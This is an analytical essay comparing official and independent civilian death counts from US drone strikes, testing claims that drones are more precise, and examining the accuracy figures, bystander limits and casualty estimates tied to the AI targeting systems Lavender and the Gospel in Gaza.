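In May 2013 President Barack Obama gave a speech defending the American drone programme, which had by then killed more than two thousand people in Pakistan alone. Crews fly drones from the ground, often from another continent, and a drone can circle over a place for hours before it fires a guided missile. Obama said that conventional air power was "far less precise than drones" and likely to cause more civilian casualties (White House transcript, *President Obama Speaks on the U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy*, 2013).

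In the speech, Obama compared drones with bombing from crewed aircraft, raids by special forces, invasion, and doing nothing, which he said would lead to far more civilian deaths. Only the comparison with crewed aircraft tests the claim about precision, because drones could easily do less harm than an invasion and still do more harm per strike than a jet. Obama also conceded a "wide gap" between official and outside counts of the civilian dead, so the result of any test depends partly on whose count it uses.

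### Two counts of the same strikes

For years officials made only scattered remarks about the toll. In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that drones had not caused "a single collateral death" in about a year. Lawfare contrasts this with figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that logged every strike it could find. The Bureau had recorded 84 to 193 civilian deaths in 2010 and 52 to 146 in 2011.

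The U.S. government did not publish totals until July 2016. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers 473 strikes over seven years and excludes Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016), published the same day, gave a much higher range for civilian deaths over the same period.

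| Count | Period | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilian deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | January 2009 to December 2015 | 473 | 64–116 | 0.14–0.25 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | The same | 473 (official number) | 380–801 | 0.80–1.69 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Obama's two full terms | 563 | 384–807 | 0.68–1.43 |

The rates in the second row are probably a little too high because they use the government's count of strikes, which is lower than the counts by outside organisations.

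The government and the newsroom nearly agree on how many people died, but not on how many of them were civilians. The government's minimum for all deaths, including fighters, was 2,436, and the newsroom called its own minimum strikingly similar. Civilians made up at most one in twenty of the dead by the official count, and about one in six by the newsroom's lowest estimate.

ODNI counted people as combatants if they belonged to an armed group fighting the United States, took a direct part in hostilities, or were "targetable" in national self-defence. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether members of an armed group are lawful targets when they are at home and not fighting, and the last category is even looser. ODNI says it did not treat every man of military age near a target as a fighter, a practice that press reports had described in 2012. It also says it counted people as non-combatants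 when it had too little evidence that they were fighters, but it does not say how much evidence was enough.

The number of civilian deaths can change greatly depending on how people of unknown status are counted. The New America Foundation, a think tank, recorded at least 258 civilians and at least 198 people of unknown status killed by drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2013. Under the laws of war, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Including the people of unknown status brings the civilian total to at least 456, close to the newsroom's minimum of 416 for the same years.

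ODNI attributed the gap mainly to its access to secret intelligence. Its analysts could use informants, video and intercepted communications to establish that a man a newspaper called a villager had been taking orders in an armed group. It added that terrorist organisations plant false stories in the local press. Both points are reasonable. Pakistan closed the tribal areas on the Afghan border to outside reporters, and the newsroom often had to piece together a death toll from contradictory local accounts, which is why its ranges are so wide.

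But secret intelligence can be wrong, and an official count based on it then repeats the error, as happened in Iraq and Syria. CNA, summarising a 2014 study by Lewis, gives this as one reason official estimates for Pakistan could be too low. In July 2008, in Deh Bala in eastern Afghanistan, American aircraft bombed a group of people walking to a wedding. A spokesman denied that any civilians had died, but an American inquiry later confirmed dozens of casualties. Investigators could reach Deh Bala because the United States had an army in Afghanistan, but it had very few people on the ground in Pakistan's tribal areas.

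The problem is worse for "signature strikes", in which crews attacked groups of unidentified men because they behaved like militants. Unnamed officials have told reporters that these made up most of the CIA's drone strikes. If the attackers did not know who the men were beforehand, they probably could not usually be sure afterwards.

ODNI gave no breakdown by year, country or strike, so nobody outside the government can compare the two counts case by case. The missing detail matters because one attack could account for most of the official minimum of 64 civilian deaths. Late in 2009 American ships fired cruise missiles carrying cluster munitions at a site in Yemen and killed as many as 41 civilians, according to an article in E-International Relations that defends drones against some of their critics. If the minimum includes all 41, it leaves 23 deaths for the other 472 strikes, and nearly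 two-thirds of the deaths in what most readers took for a count of drone victims came from an attack without a drone.

The official range is very probably too low. The official who wrote Obama's targeting policy said in an interview for *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) that "the U.S. figures undercount civilian casualties". Pakistan's government told a United Nations investigator that drones had killed at least 400 civilians and probably 200 more, and it thought these figures were low. Pakistan had political reasons to publicise such deaths, and its figures cover a different period, but they are far closer to the newsroom's than to the official U.S. figures.

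### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Afghanistan allows a more direct test of Obama's claim, because drones and crewed aircraft flew there in the same war and the military kept records of both. Lewis used those classified records to compare the two between mid-2010 and mid-2011. Only a summary is public. According to its opening paragraph, which the geographer Derek Gregory reproduced on the blog Geographical Imaginations, drone strikes hurt about as many civilians "per incident" as crewed aircraft did, but were about ten times as likely to hurt civilians "per engagement".

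Newspapers reported that drones had caused ten times as many civilian casualties. That was a misreading, and Lewis explained why in a message published in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. An engagement is any use of force against a target. An incident, in this study, is an engagement that hurt civilians. The two measures fit together in one line:

casualties per engagement = share of engagements that hurt civilians × casualties in each engagement that did

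Drone engagements were about ten times as likely as those by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties, and the number of casualties per incident was similar. Harm per engagement was therefore about ten times as high for drones, but total harm also depends on how often each was used. Drones accounted for 5 or 6 percent of the weapons released from aircraft in that period. If their share of engagements was similar, they would have caused a little over a third of the civilian casualties from the air. Lewis confirmed that the finding did not mean drones had hurt more civilians in total, and added that the rate was for one country at one time and would not necessarily recur.

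Obama said nearly the opposite about drones in general, so even a finding from one war and one year counts against his claim. The finding doesn't show that the aircraft themselves were to blame. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who ran a group that campaigns for civilians in war, partly blamed the limited training that drone operators and video analysts received in avoiding civilian harm. Commanders wanted more drone flights every year, and training took time away from flying. Lewis found a wider lack of training before 2009, when units on their way to Afghanistan often learned about civilian casualties only from a legal briefing, which some of them called inadequate. The military later added exercises based on real incidents.

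Mission type could also explain part of the gap, because targets were not randomly assigned to drones and jets. Suppose that attacks on fighters in the open hurt civilians 1 percent of the time, and attacks on people whom a crew has judged hostile from their behaviour do so 20 percent of the time. If 5 percent of jet attacks and 90 percent of drone attacks were of the second kind, drone attacks would hurt civilians about nine times as often, even with no difference in the aircraft or crews. These numbers are invented, and they have to be extreme to produce the gap, so mission type probably explains some of it but is unlikely to explain all of it. Outside researchers cannot settle the question because the records needed to separate the missions remain classified.

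The aircraft may have mattered too. Drones carry much the same cameras and missiles as crewed aircraft, but their video reaches the crew by satellite and can blur, lag or drop out. However, a drone can wait for a better moment to strike when a jet would have to leave to refuel.

Sorting strikes by the aircraft that fired can also hide a drone's part in them. In February 2010 a Predator drone crew in Uruzgan province followed three vehicles and took the people in them for Taliban fighters. Helicopters then attacked and killed between 15 and 21 civilians. A simple tally would list this as a strike by crewed aircraft, although the misidentification began with people watching drone video. (The attack happened a few months before the period that Lewis studied.)

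### Thirty-five times, fifty-nine times

In April 2016 Micah Zenko and Amelia Mae Wolf of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reported that drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed 35 times as many civilians per strike as crewed aircraft did on conventional battlefields. When the official drone totals came out that July, critics compared them with the official totals for Iraq and Syria and got a ratio of 59.

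The figure of 59 can be reconstructed from official counts. The midpoint of the government's range is 90 deaths in 473 strikes, or 0.19 per strike. By June 2016 the coalition against Islamic State had acknowledged 41 civilian deaths in 12,896 strikes, or about 0.003 per strike. The first rate is a little under 60 times the second.

Both numbers came from governments, but they undercounted by very different amounts. According to the article in E-International Relations, the official drone toll was between a quarter and a half of independent estimates, while the coalition's toll was about one thirty-fourth of Airwars' figure. Much of the apparent difference in harm therefore reflected how fully officials had acknowledged the deaths in each campaign. The article predicted that the coalition's number would rise as investigations caught up, and it did. By 2023 the coalition had acknowledged 1,437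 casualties, more than a sixth of Airwars' minimum count of 8,198 deaths (Airwars, 2023). The survey of bombed sites in northern Iraq had already shown that the early official numbers were highly unreliable.

Zenko and Wolf used independent counts for the drone campaigns, but for Iraq and Syria they averaged Airwars' count of 1,118 deaths with the Pentagon's 35. This roughly halved the toll from crewed aircraft. They also counted strikes for drones but individual bombs for crewed aircraft, although an average coalition strike involved about 3.4 bombs. The table removes these choices one at a time, using only Iraq and Syria for crewed aircraft. The published ratio of 35 also covered Afghanistan, which is presumably why the table's starting ratio is different.

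| Calculation | Drone campaigns | Iraq and Syria | Ratio of drone to crewed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 death per 1.6 strikes | 1 death per 72 bombs | 45 |
| Without the Pentagon's count | 1 per 1.6 strikes | 1 per 37 bombs | 23 |
| Strikes on both sides | 1 per 1.6 strikes | 1 per 11 strikes | 7 |
| Only the years 2014 to 2016 | 1 per 15 strikes | 1 per 10 strikes | 0.7 |

The last step reverses the result. The drone figures went back to 2009, when each strike in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed an average of 1.7 civilians. By 2015 the average had fallen to about 0.05. The bombing of Iraq and Syria began in August 2014, so the original analysis compared the drone programme's worst years with a campaign that began after the programme had improved.

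This does not prove Obama's claim either. The last row counts 130 drone strikes and fewer than nine deaths from them, so four or five more deaths, which a single bad strike can cause, would have made the two rates equal. Strikes also vary in size, because the American command defined a strike as one or more attacks in roughly the same place. One "strike" in November 2015 destroyed 283 oil trucks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Crewed aircraft therefore look worse per strike than they would if drone strikes were as big. The settings differed too, since drones targeted individuals who lived among civilians, while much of the bombing in Iraq and Syria supported troops along a front.

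The article also uses figures from Afghanistan in 2015, when drones carried out 91 of 135 American strikes but accounted for only 14 of at least 60 civilian deaths. That is 0.15 deaths per drone strike and about 1.05 per crewed strike. In October, a crewed gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. Assuming the total of 60 includes all 42, excluding that attack lowers the crewed rate to about 0.09, below the drone rate. Because one strike can change which aircraft appears safer, the data can't support a ratio of 35 or a confident claim in the other direction.

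Zenko and Wolf admit in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?* that no wholly reliable data exist. Their comparison was still useful as a challenge to officials who had claimed that drones were more precise without publishing any numbers. After the corrections, neither 35 nor 59 is a sound estimate of how much more harm drones do.

### The "near certainty" rule in Pakistan

A stricter rule for approving strikes may explain the steep fall in deaths per strike. In his 2013 speech Obama said that, outside war zones, the United States would strike only with "near-certainty" that no civilian would be killed or injured. The policy also required near certainty that the target was the right person, and it allowed strikes only against people who posed a continuing and imminent threat to Americans and could not feasibly be captured. The earlier standard had been "reasonable" certainty, which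 allowed some civilian deaths. The new rule should lower both the share of wrong targets (m) and the deaths of bystanders in correct strikes (b) in the formula for total harm, even with the same missile.

Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, all at Cornell University, tried to measure the rule's effect with the newsroom's data on Pakistan. They chose July 2011 as the cutoff. Before then, 263 strikes killed about 607 civilians, or 2.3 per strike. Afterwards, 167 strikes killed about 90, or 0.5 per strike. (The death tolls are midpoints of the newsroom's lowest and highest estimates.) This simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from a decline that was already under way.

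#### How the method works

Regression discontinuity estimates the effect of a rule that starts at a sharp threshold. For example, a college might give a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 70 in an exam. Students who score 69 and 71 are much alike, so if those with 71 earn noticeably more later, the scholarship is the likely reason. In Pakistan the threshold is July 2011. Raman and colleagues assume that the campaign just before that date resembled the campaign just after it, except for the rule.

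They added up civilian deaths for each month and numbered the months by their distance from the cutoff. They then fitted one straight line to the months before and another to the months after, giving the most weight to months near the cutoff:

deaths = α + β × after + γ × month + δ × (after × month) + error

The variable "after" is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. The terms with γ and δ allow for an existing trend in the toll, with a different slope on each side of the cutoff. The estimate of the rule's effect is β, the vertical gap between the two lines at the cutoff. If the toll were only declining steadily, the two lines would meet there and β would be close to zero.

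The researchers date the rule from July 2011, although Obama did not announce it until May 2013, because officials who had carried it out told them that commanders were already applying the stricter standard 18 to 30 months before the announcement. Using the public date would count strikes under the new rule as strikes under the old one. By May 2013 the civilian toll had also fallen so far that there was little left to reduce.

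The interviews gave only a range of about a year, so the researchers also ran a test that searches a series for the point where its trend changes most sharply. It suggested a break between May and August 2011, which supports the officials' memory. But researchers who search casualty figures for the biggest change and then measure it are likely to find a big one, and the usual calculations of statistical certainty don't allow for that search.

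#### What they found

| Outcome | Estimate, automatically chosen window | p-value | Estimate, 48-month window | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths per month | 12.6 fewer | 0.07 | 8.5 fewer | 0.14 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.2 fewer | 0.10 | 1.1 fewer | 0.23 |
| Combatants' share of the dead | 20 points higher | 0.09 | 12 points higher | 0.15 |

A window is the number of months on each side of the cutoff that enter the calculation. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the true effect were zero, and the usual standard is a value below 0.05. None of the estimates in the table meets that standard, although the headline result of about 12 fewer deaths a month does under a less cautious method of measuring uncertainty. The researchers also found no jump when they analysed strikes individually instead of by month. They attribute this to the policy's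 aim of cutting the overall toll. But the rule worked by deciding whether individual strikes went ahead, so a jump would be most expected at that level.

The estimate of lives saved came from a simulation of what would have happened without the rule. The simulation gave each later strike a death toll drawn at random from Obama's earlier strikes. Over 5,000 repetitions, the average was 2.8 deaths per strike. Subtracting the actual deaths from the simulated total left 320 people whom the rule had supposedly saved.

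That figure depends heavily on the assumption that, without the rule, strikes would have kept killing 2.8 civilians each. The toll was already falling. In 2010, a year before the cutoff, the midpoint of the newsroom's estimates was about 138 civilian deaths, and independent databases recorded about 117 strikes in the three countries, most of them in Pakistan, which works out to roughly 1.2 deaths per strike. If the simulation had used 1.2 instead of 2.8, it would have given fewer than 100 averted deaths. The share of strikes that killed any civilians had also fallen, from about two-thirds before 2008 to a third in 2008 and 2009 and then to about one in seven.

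#### What else changed

The method fails if something else that affects civilian deaths changed at about the same time. American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, the first month of the range in which the computer found the break. Obama said in 2013 that the backlash had damaged relations so badly that the two countries were only beginning to repair them. The CIA may have become more cautious about strikes that would anger Pakistan further, whatever the formal standard was.

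The researchers raise other possible explanations. By 2011 the drone campaign had killed many of its most important targets, and commanders might have accepted fewer risks to reach minor ones. Militants may have changed their habits in ways that made them easier to attack alone. Cameras and missiles were also improving. The researchers report that neither the number of strikes nor the number of combatants killed changed abruptly at the cutoff, which is good evidence against a sudden shortage of targets. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that commanders carried out the same number of strikes but chose them more cautiously, which could have resulted from diplomacy as easily as from the rule.

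According to E-International Relations, the government later disclosed that the 2013 policy had never covered parts of Pakistan, where signature strikes could continue. This does not invalidate the Cornell study, which concerns the practice that officials described from 2011 onwards, but it makes it harder to say which strikes came under which standard.

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the researchers wrote that the rule almost eliminated civilian casualties with no loss of security at home. The newsroom's figures roughly match the casualty claim, with seven civilian deaths from 61 strikes after May 2013, but crediting the rule with the whole decline goes too far. The rule probably saved lives, since it required commanders to refuse strikes they had previously allowed, and a fall of this size is hard to explain by better equipment alone. The number of lives saved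 could be anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred.

Such a rule also depends on what the people applying it can see. In January 2015 a CIA strike in Pakistan killed two hostages the agency did not know were there.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

The clearest example of misplaced certainty is the strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. The drone crew hit the car it was aiming at, but the military had mistaken the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for an Islamic State militant. The strike killed him and nine other civilians.

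The military's investigation, which the New York Times obtained and Airwars analysed, shows how observers took ordinary behaviour as evidence of a threat. Ahmadi drove to several places around the city on errands. Observers noted that he loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", as someone might handle explosives, but he was loading water for people who needed aid, which was part of his normal work.

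As with the Razzo family's houses, long surveillance was useful only if each new observation added information. Suppose, for illustration, that the analysts started out 10 percent sure that the driver was a bomber, then saw six things that were each one and a half times as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. If the six were independent, they would raise the probability to about 56 percent. But someone who delivers water will make several stops, load heavy containers, handle them with care and drive on, so all six observations may have the same innocent explanation. In that case they should count as roughly one observation, which would raise the probability only to about 14 percent. Because of confirmation bias, analysts are tempted to count all six.

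Investigators also noted that trees and an overhang above the courtyard limited the video's view and obscured the civilians. Even if Ahmadi had been a bomber, the crew would have fired into a family's courtyard without knowing who was in it. The strike therefore involved both a misidentified target and undetected bystanders.

After the strike, a service member described the explosions as "massive", and the military at first took this as proof that the car had held explosives. Officials later judged that a propane or gas tank had probably caused the second blast.

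Raman and colleagues suggest that a near-certainty rule, which did not apply in declared war zones such as Afghanistan, might have prevented mistakes like this one. It might have done so if it had forced someone to establish who the driver was before approving the strike. But such a rule mostly restrains people who have doubts, and the observers were wrongly certain. A rule requiring them to look for an innocent explanation and test it might be more useful. Lewis reports that operations alongside Afghan forces tended to hurt fewer civilians, and he attributes this partly to the Afghans' better understanding of which behaviour was normal locally. A colleague who knew how aid workers in Kabul spent their days could have helped here.

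Reporters could visit Ahmadi's home and workplace within days because he died in a capital city. If the same strike had hit a car in a closed district of Pakistan's tribal areas, the US government might well have counted him among the combatants.

### Changes in how people live and move

Interviewers near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border met people who lived in constant fear of strikes. Raman and colleagues quote one who said that people tried to avoid visiting each other's homes and getting to know strangers, because nobody could tell who might be a target. This caution is sensible if missiles hit houses where a target is visiting. Such interviews can describe fear in detail but can't show how widespread it is.

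Researchers can use phone records to compare how much people near a strike called and travelled before and after it, without interviewing them. Phone companies log the mast that carries each call, which gives the caller's rough location. The political scientist Fotini Christia and colleagues used such records to study drone strikes in Yemen, and found that calls and movement rose sharply in the affected areas right after a strike.

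The method has an advantage over casualty counts because it doesn't require anyone to decide who was a civilian. It can also detect disruption after a strike that killed only its intended target, which would be listed as harmless to civilians in every count that Washington and its critics dispute. But it misses people without phones, who in rural Yemen may include many of the poorest. The log also doesn't show why someone travelled, so a man fleeing in fear looks much the same as one rushing to check whether his brother is alive.

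## Target lists produced with AI in Gaza

Phone records, which researchers used in Yemen to study what people did after a strike, reportedly also helped Israeli intelligence choose whom to strike in Gaza. Militants led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, had attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. Two days later the Israeli army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said of the bombing of Gaza that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". By 2 November the army was quoting an intelligence official who said that an AI system called Habsora, or the Gospel, found targets for precise strikes that did great damage to the enemy and little to non-combatants.

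Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. All of them spoke anonymously, and the army denies much of what they said.

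### What the two systems do

The Gospel combines large amounts of surveillance data and recommends buildings to attack, including homes where it locates suspected members of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in 2021 the system produced 100 a day.

In earlier wars the air force had run out of worthwhile targets within three weeks. This time it struck 15,000 in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with at most 122 a day in the 2014 war. The Gospel can't account for all of that rise, because the army was also attacking more kinds of places. Half of the 2,687 targets it hit in the first five days were "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources said the army attacked these mainly to shock civilians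 into putting pressure on Hamas. The air force said each attack had a legitimate military target.

Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers had trained it on data about known militants so that it could learn their typical characteristics. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described such a machine in a book without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious traits include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

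The army wanted such a tool because it had changed its policy. Previously it had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after officers had built a case against each one. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, and it did not know who most of the junior members were.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gives a very different account. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, and that neither can be the sole basis for a target. It says an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm. The IDF also told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict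 whether a person is a terrorist".

That last denial is hard to square with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. The colonel described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. The army had used it in 2021. (The colonel also stressed that humans make the final decision, as the army does.)

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the army's and the officers' accounts can be partly reconciled, since they largely agree on what the tools do. It also describes claims that legal advisers and senior intelligence officers review the machine's proposals in a "target room" and sometimes reject them. The army may be describing its rules, and the officers what they did in practice. But the accounts contradict each other on whether anyone had to check the evidence against a junior suspect, a requirement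 the officers say the army dropped.

Six anonymous accounts cannot establish how common it was for officers to treat Lavender's list as an order, and the sources disagree about timing. Sources said the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war, while one officer said mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Still, some officers probably did treat the list as an order, because several described the same shortcut and at least one of them defended it.

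### The 90 percent figure

Lavender's 90 percent accuracy figure comes from one check. According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and judged how often it was right about their affiliation with Hamas. The figure of 37,000 people comes from four of the officers, one of whom, a senior officer called B., described it as the system's peak output. The army denies that any such kill list existed. If both figures are right and apply to the same list, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people.

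Staff sampled people whom Lavender had already flagged, so the 90 percent is precision in the statistical sense and already accounts for the low base rate of fighters. The army's intelligence database later listed 47,653 active fighters, about 2 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million people. If Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 of the rest, its false alarm rate was only 0.16 percent. That rate would look excellent on a benchmark, but in a population this size it still puts thousands of civilians on a target list.

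The sample was large enough to give a rough figure. If it contained 300 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the list's accuracy runs from about 87 to 93 percent, which means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names out of 37,000. This interval accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that the checkers' labels were correct and that the list stayed the same.

Intelligence staff decided what counted as correct, and nobody has published their criteria. They reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a police officer or rescue worker could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used an equally loose definition,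 they would have counted some civilians in the sample as correct identifications. If one in ten of the people who passed the check were such civilians, the list would include another 3,330 civilians, about 7,000 in all.

The list also changed after the check. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked "at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores from the model, so the error rate should rise. Suppose, for illustration, that a list of 20,000 is 90 percent correct and a lower threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 70 percent are fighters. The full list would have 7,100 wrong names and be 81 percent correct, but officers could still cite the earlier check.

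The sample also could not show whether a bomb would reach the right man. Lavender linked people to phones, and Gazans often lost their phones or gave them away. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The name on the list could then be correct even though the army tracked and killed someone else. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the army used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

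The 3,700 are people wrongly listed and not people killed. Nobody has published how many of those on the list the army attacked.

### Choices outside the model

According to the officers, the army decided to attack the people on the list in their homes. Programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked hundreds or thousands of people at a time and alerted an officer when one of them went home. One source reported adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system without asking anyone, because the pace of attacks had slowed. The officers agreed with the army that Hamas hides among civilians, but said that in these cases nobody was using the house for military activity. The army denies that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

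Bombing homes was deadly for families before Lavender existed. The Associated Press found that about 89 percent of the people killed in air strikes on family homes in the 2014 war were unarmed residents. According to United Nations figures, 6,120 people, more than half of those killed in the first month of the war that began in October 2023, came from 1,340 families.

The army also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Two officers put the limit for a junior militant at 15 or 20. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five and later rose again. The limit of five made it difficult to attack when a whole family was home, he said. The army accepted more than 100 deaths for some senior commanders. In the American campaign against Islamic State, the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero, and a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission.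 The IDF says it weighs each strike individually and never by category.

Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save expensive ones. The unguided bombs often brought down the whole house. The army replied that most of its munitions are guided, and that aircraft computers calculate a precise release point for the rest. Both accounts may be true, since American intelligence estimated that about 45 percent of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. But better aim would not have protected a man's family when the army was aiming at his house.

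B. reported spending 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to check that the voice on the phone was a man's, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. At that pace one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch a phone passed to a militant's wife but not one passed to his son.

#### Estimating who was in the house

Officers needed to estimate how many civilians were in a targeted house. According to +972 Magazine, software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the area. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* describes a similar model based on phone use across a neighbourhood.

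An average like this can be right for the district and badly wrong for a single house. Families usually leave or stay together, so half of the houses might be empty and the other half full. Officers bombed a house when the suspect was there, which made it more likely to be one of the full ones. They would then expect five bystanders where there were nearly ten, and the underestimate would make approval more likely. Displaced relatives could raise the number further. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

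Sometimes the suspect had left before the strike. One source described learning that a man was home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had left with his family, and two other families with children were inside.

Officers said the army had stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior militants. If so, it could not measure how often those strikes hit the wrong person or how many bystanders they killed, and it never tested the 90 percent figure against results.

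#### How much a better list would help

The formula for total harm shows that the list's accuracy matters little once these choices are fixed. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that each strike on a wrongly listed man kills him and the bystanders in the house.

| Situation | Strikes | Share of wrong targets | Bystanders killed per strike | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 5 | 5,100 |
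| Perfect list, with correct names replacing wrong ones | 1,000 | 0% | 5 | 5,000 |
| Perfect list, with wrong names simply removed | 900 | 0% | 5 | 4,500 |
| Original list, stricter limit on bystanders | 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 1,100 |

In this example, correcting every error on the list saves between 100 and 600 people, while a stricter limit saves 4,000. In practice the stricter limit would save more, because it would also rule out many strikes. This doesn't excuse the errors, but it suggests that the argument over the 90 percent figure has drawn attention away from larger causes of death.

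### Who died

Gaza's health ministry, which is part of the Hamas government, publishes the names and ages of the dead but doesn't separate fighters from civilians. Its death toll passed 73,000 in June 2026. Israeli officials long dismissed the count. In January 2026 Israeli newspapers reported that the army accepted a total of around 70,000, but a spokesman said the reports "do not reflect official data", according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*.

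The best check on the total is a household survey by Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), reported in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*. Palestinian fieldworkers interviewed 2,000 households, and the researchers estimated that about 75,200 people had died violently by 5 January 2025, compared with the 49,090 the ministry had recorded. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2 percent of the dead, close to the ministry's own breakdown. The survey relies on families' reports and can't identify fighters, and surveys of this kind tend to miss households with no survivors. Still, its results make it very hard to argue that the ministry was inflating the total.

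The ages and sexes of the dead set a rough upper limit on the share who were fighters. In August 2025 the UN humanitarian office's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot* (OCHA, 2025) listed 27,605 men under 65 among the 60,199 dead in the ministry's breakdown, or 46 percent. If all of these men, and no one else, had been fighters, 54 percent of the dead would still have been civilians. The true share must be well above that, since most men in Gaza were not fighters. For Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's claim of one civilian killed for each fighter to be true, the dead would have to include more fighters than the number of men under 65 on this list. The limit is rough because the armed groups may have had some teenage fighters and the ministry may have missed men who died in tunnels.

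The army's own intelligence gives a much lower number of fighters killed. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports totals obtained from a classified database that tracks named militants. By May 2025 it listed 7,330 as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Compared with the ministry's toll of 53,000 at the time, these figures imply that about 83 percent of the dead were civilians.

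The phrase "at least" in the headline is questionable. The method counts every death as civilian unless the database names the person as a dead fighter. Intelligence sources said that the database omits fighters whom the army could not identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. For a toll of 53,000, 83 percent is therefore closer to a maximum. But the true toll was probably much higher, which would raise the civilian share if most of the missing dead were civilians. The army at first did not dispute the numbers, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why.

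Israeli officials have given far higher counts of dead fighters, including 20,000 from the departing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, in January 2025. That would make civilians about 59 percent of the ministry's toll at the time, or 73 percent of the survey's. A security source said that the army's earlier figures relied largely on commanders' reports of how many fighters they had killed. One battalion recorded about 100 dead as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed.

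In *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* (July 2026), The Jerusalem Post infers from official Israeli numbers that civilians were at least 60 percent of the dead in 2023 and 2024 and a larger share in 2025. It says the civilian share has been below half since the October 2025 ceasefire, citing 420 dead fighters among roughly 1,000 people killed. Those figures would make civilians about 58 percent of the dead, so the claim holds only if Hamas killed more than 160 of the 1,000 or the army killed more fighters than it counted. The newspaper mentions "dozens" of killings by Hamas.

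This evidence is consistent with civilians making up about 60 to 85 percent of those killed in the war up to the ceasefire. The upper half of that range seems more likely, because the low estimates depend on the least reliable counts of fighters.

### What the deaths can show about AI

No public data isolate the effect of Lavender or the Gospel on any of these numbers. The death toll includes people killed by artillery and ground troops, in attacks on tunnels and in strikes on commanders whom officers had researched by hand. No published record links a death to a recommendation from either system. The army also adopted Lavender's lists while it was loosening its bystander limits and cutting back on warning shots, so before-and-after figures could not separate the effect of the lists from the effect of those changes. The figures for Maven in Somalia have the same weakness.

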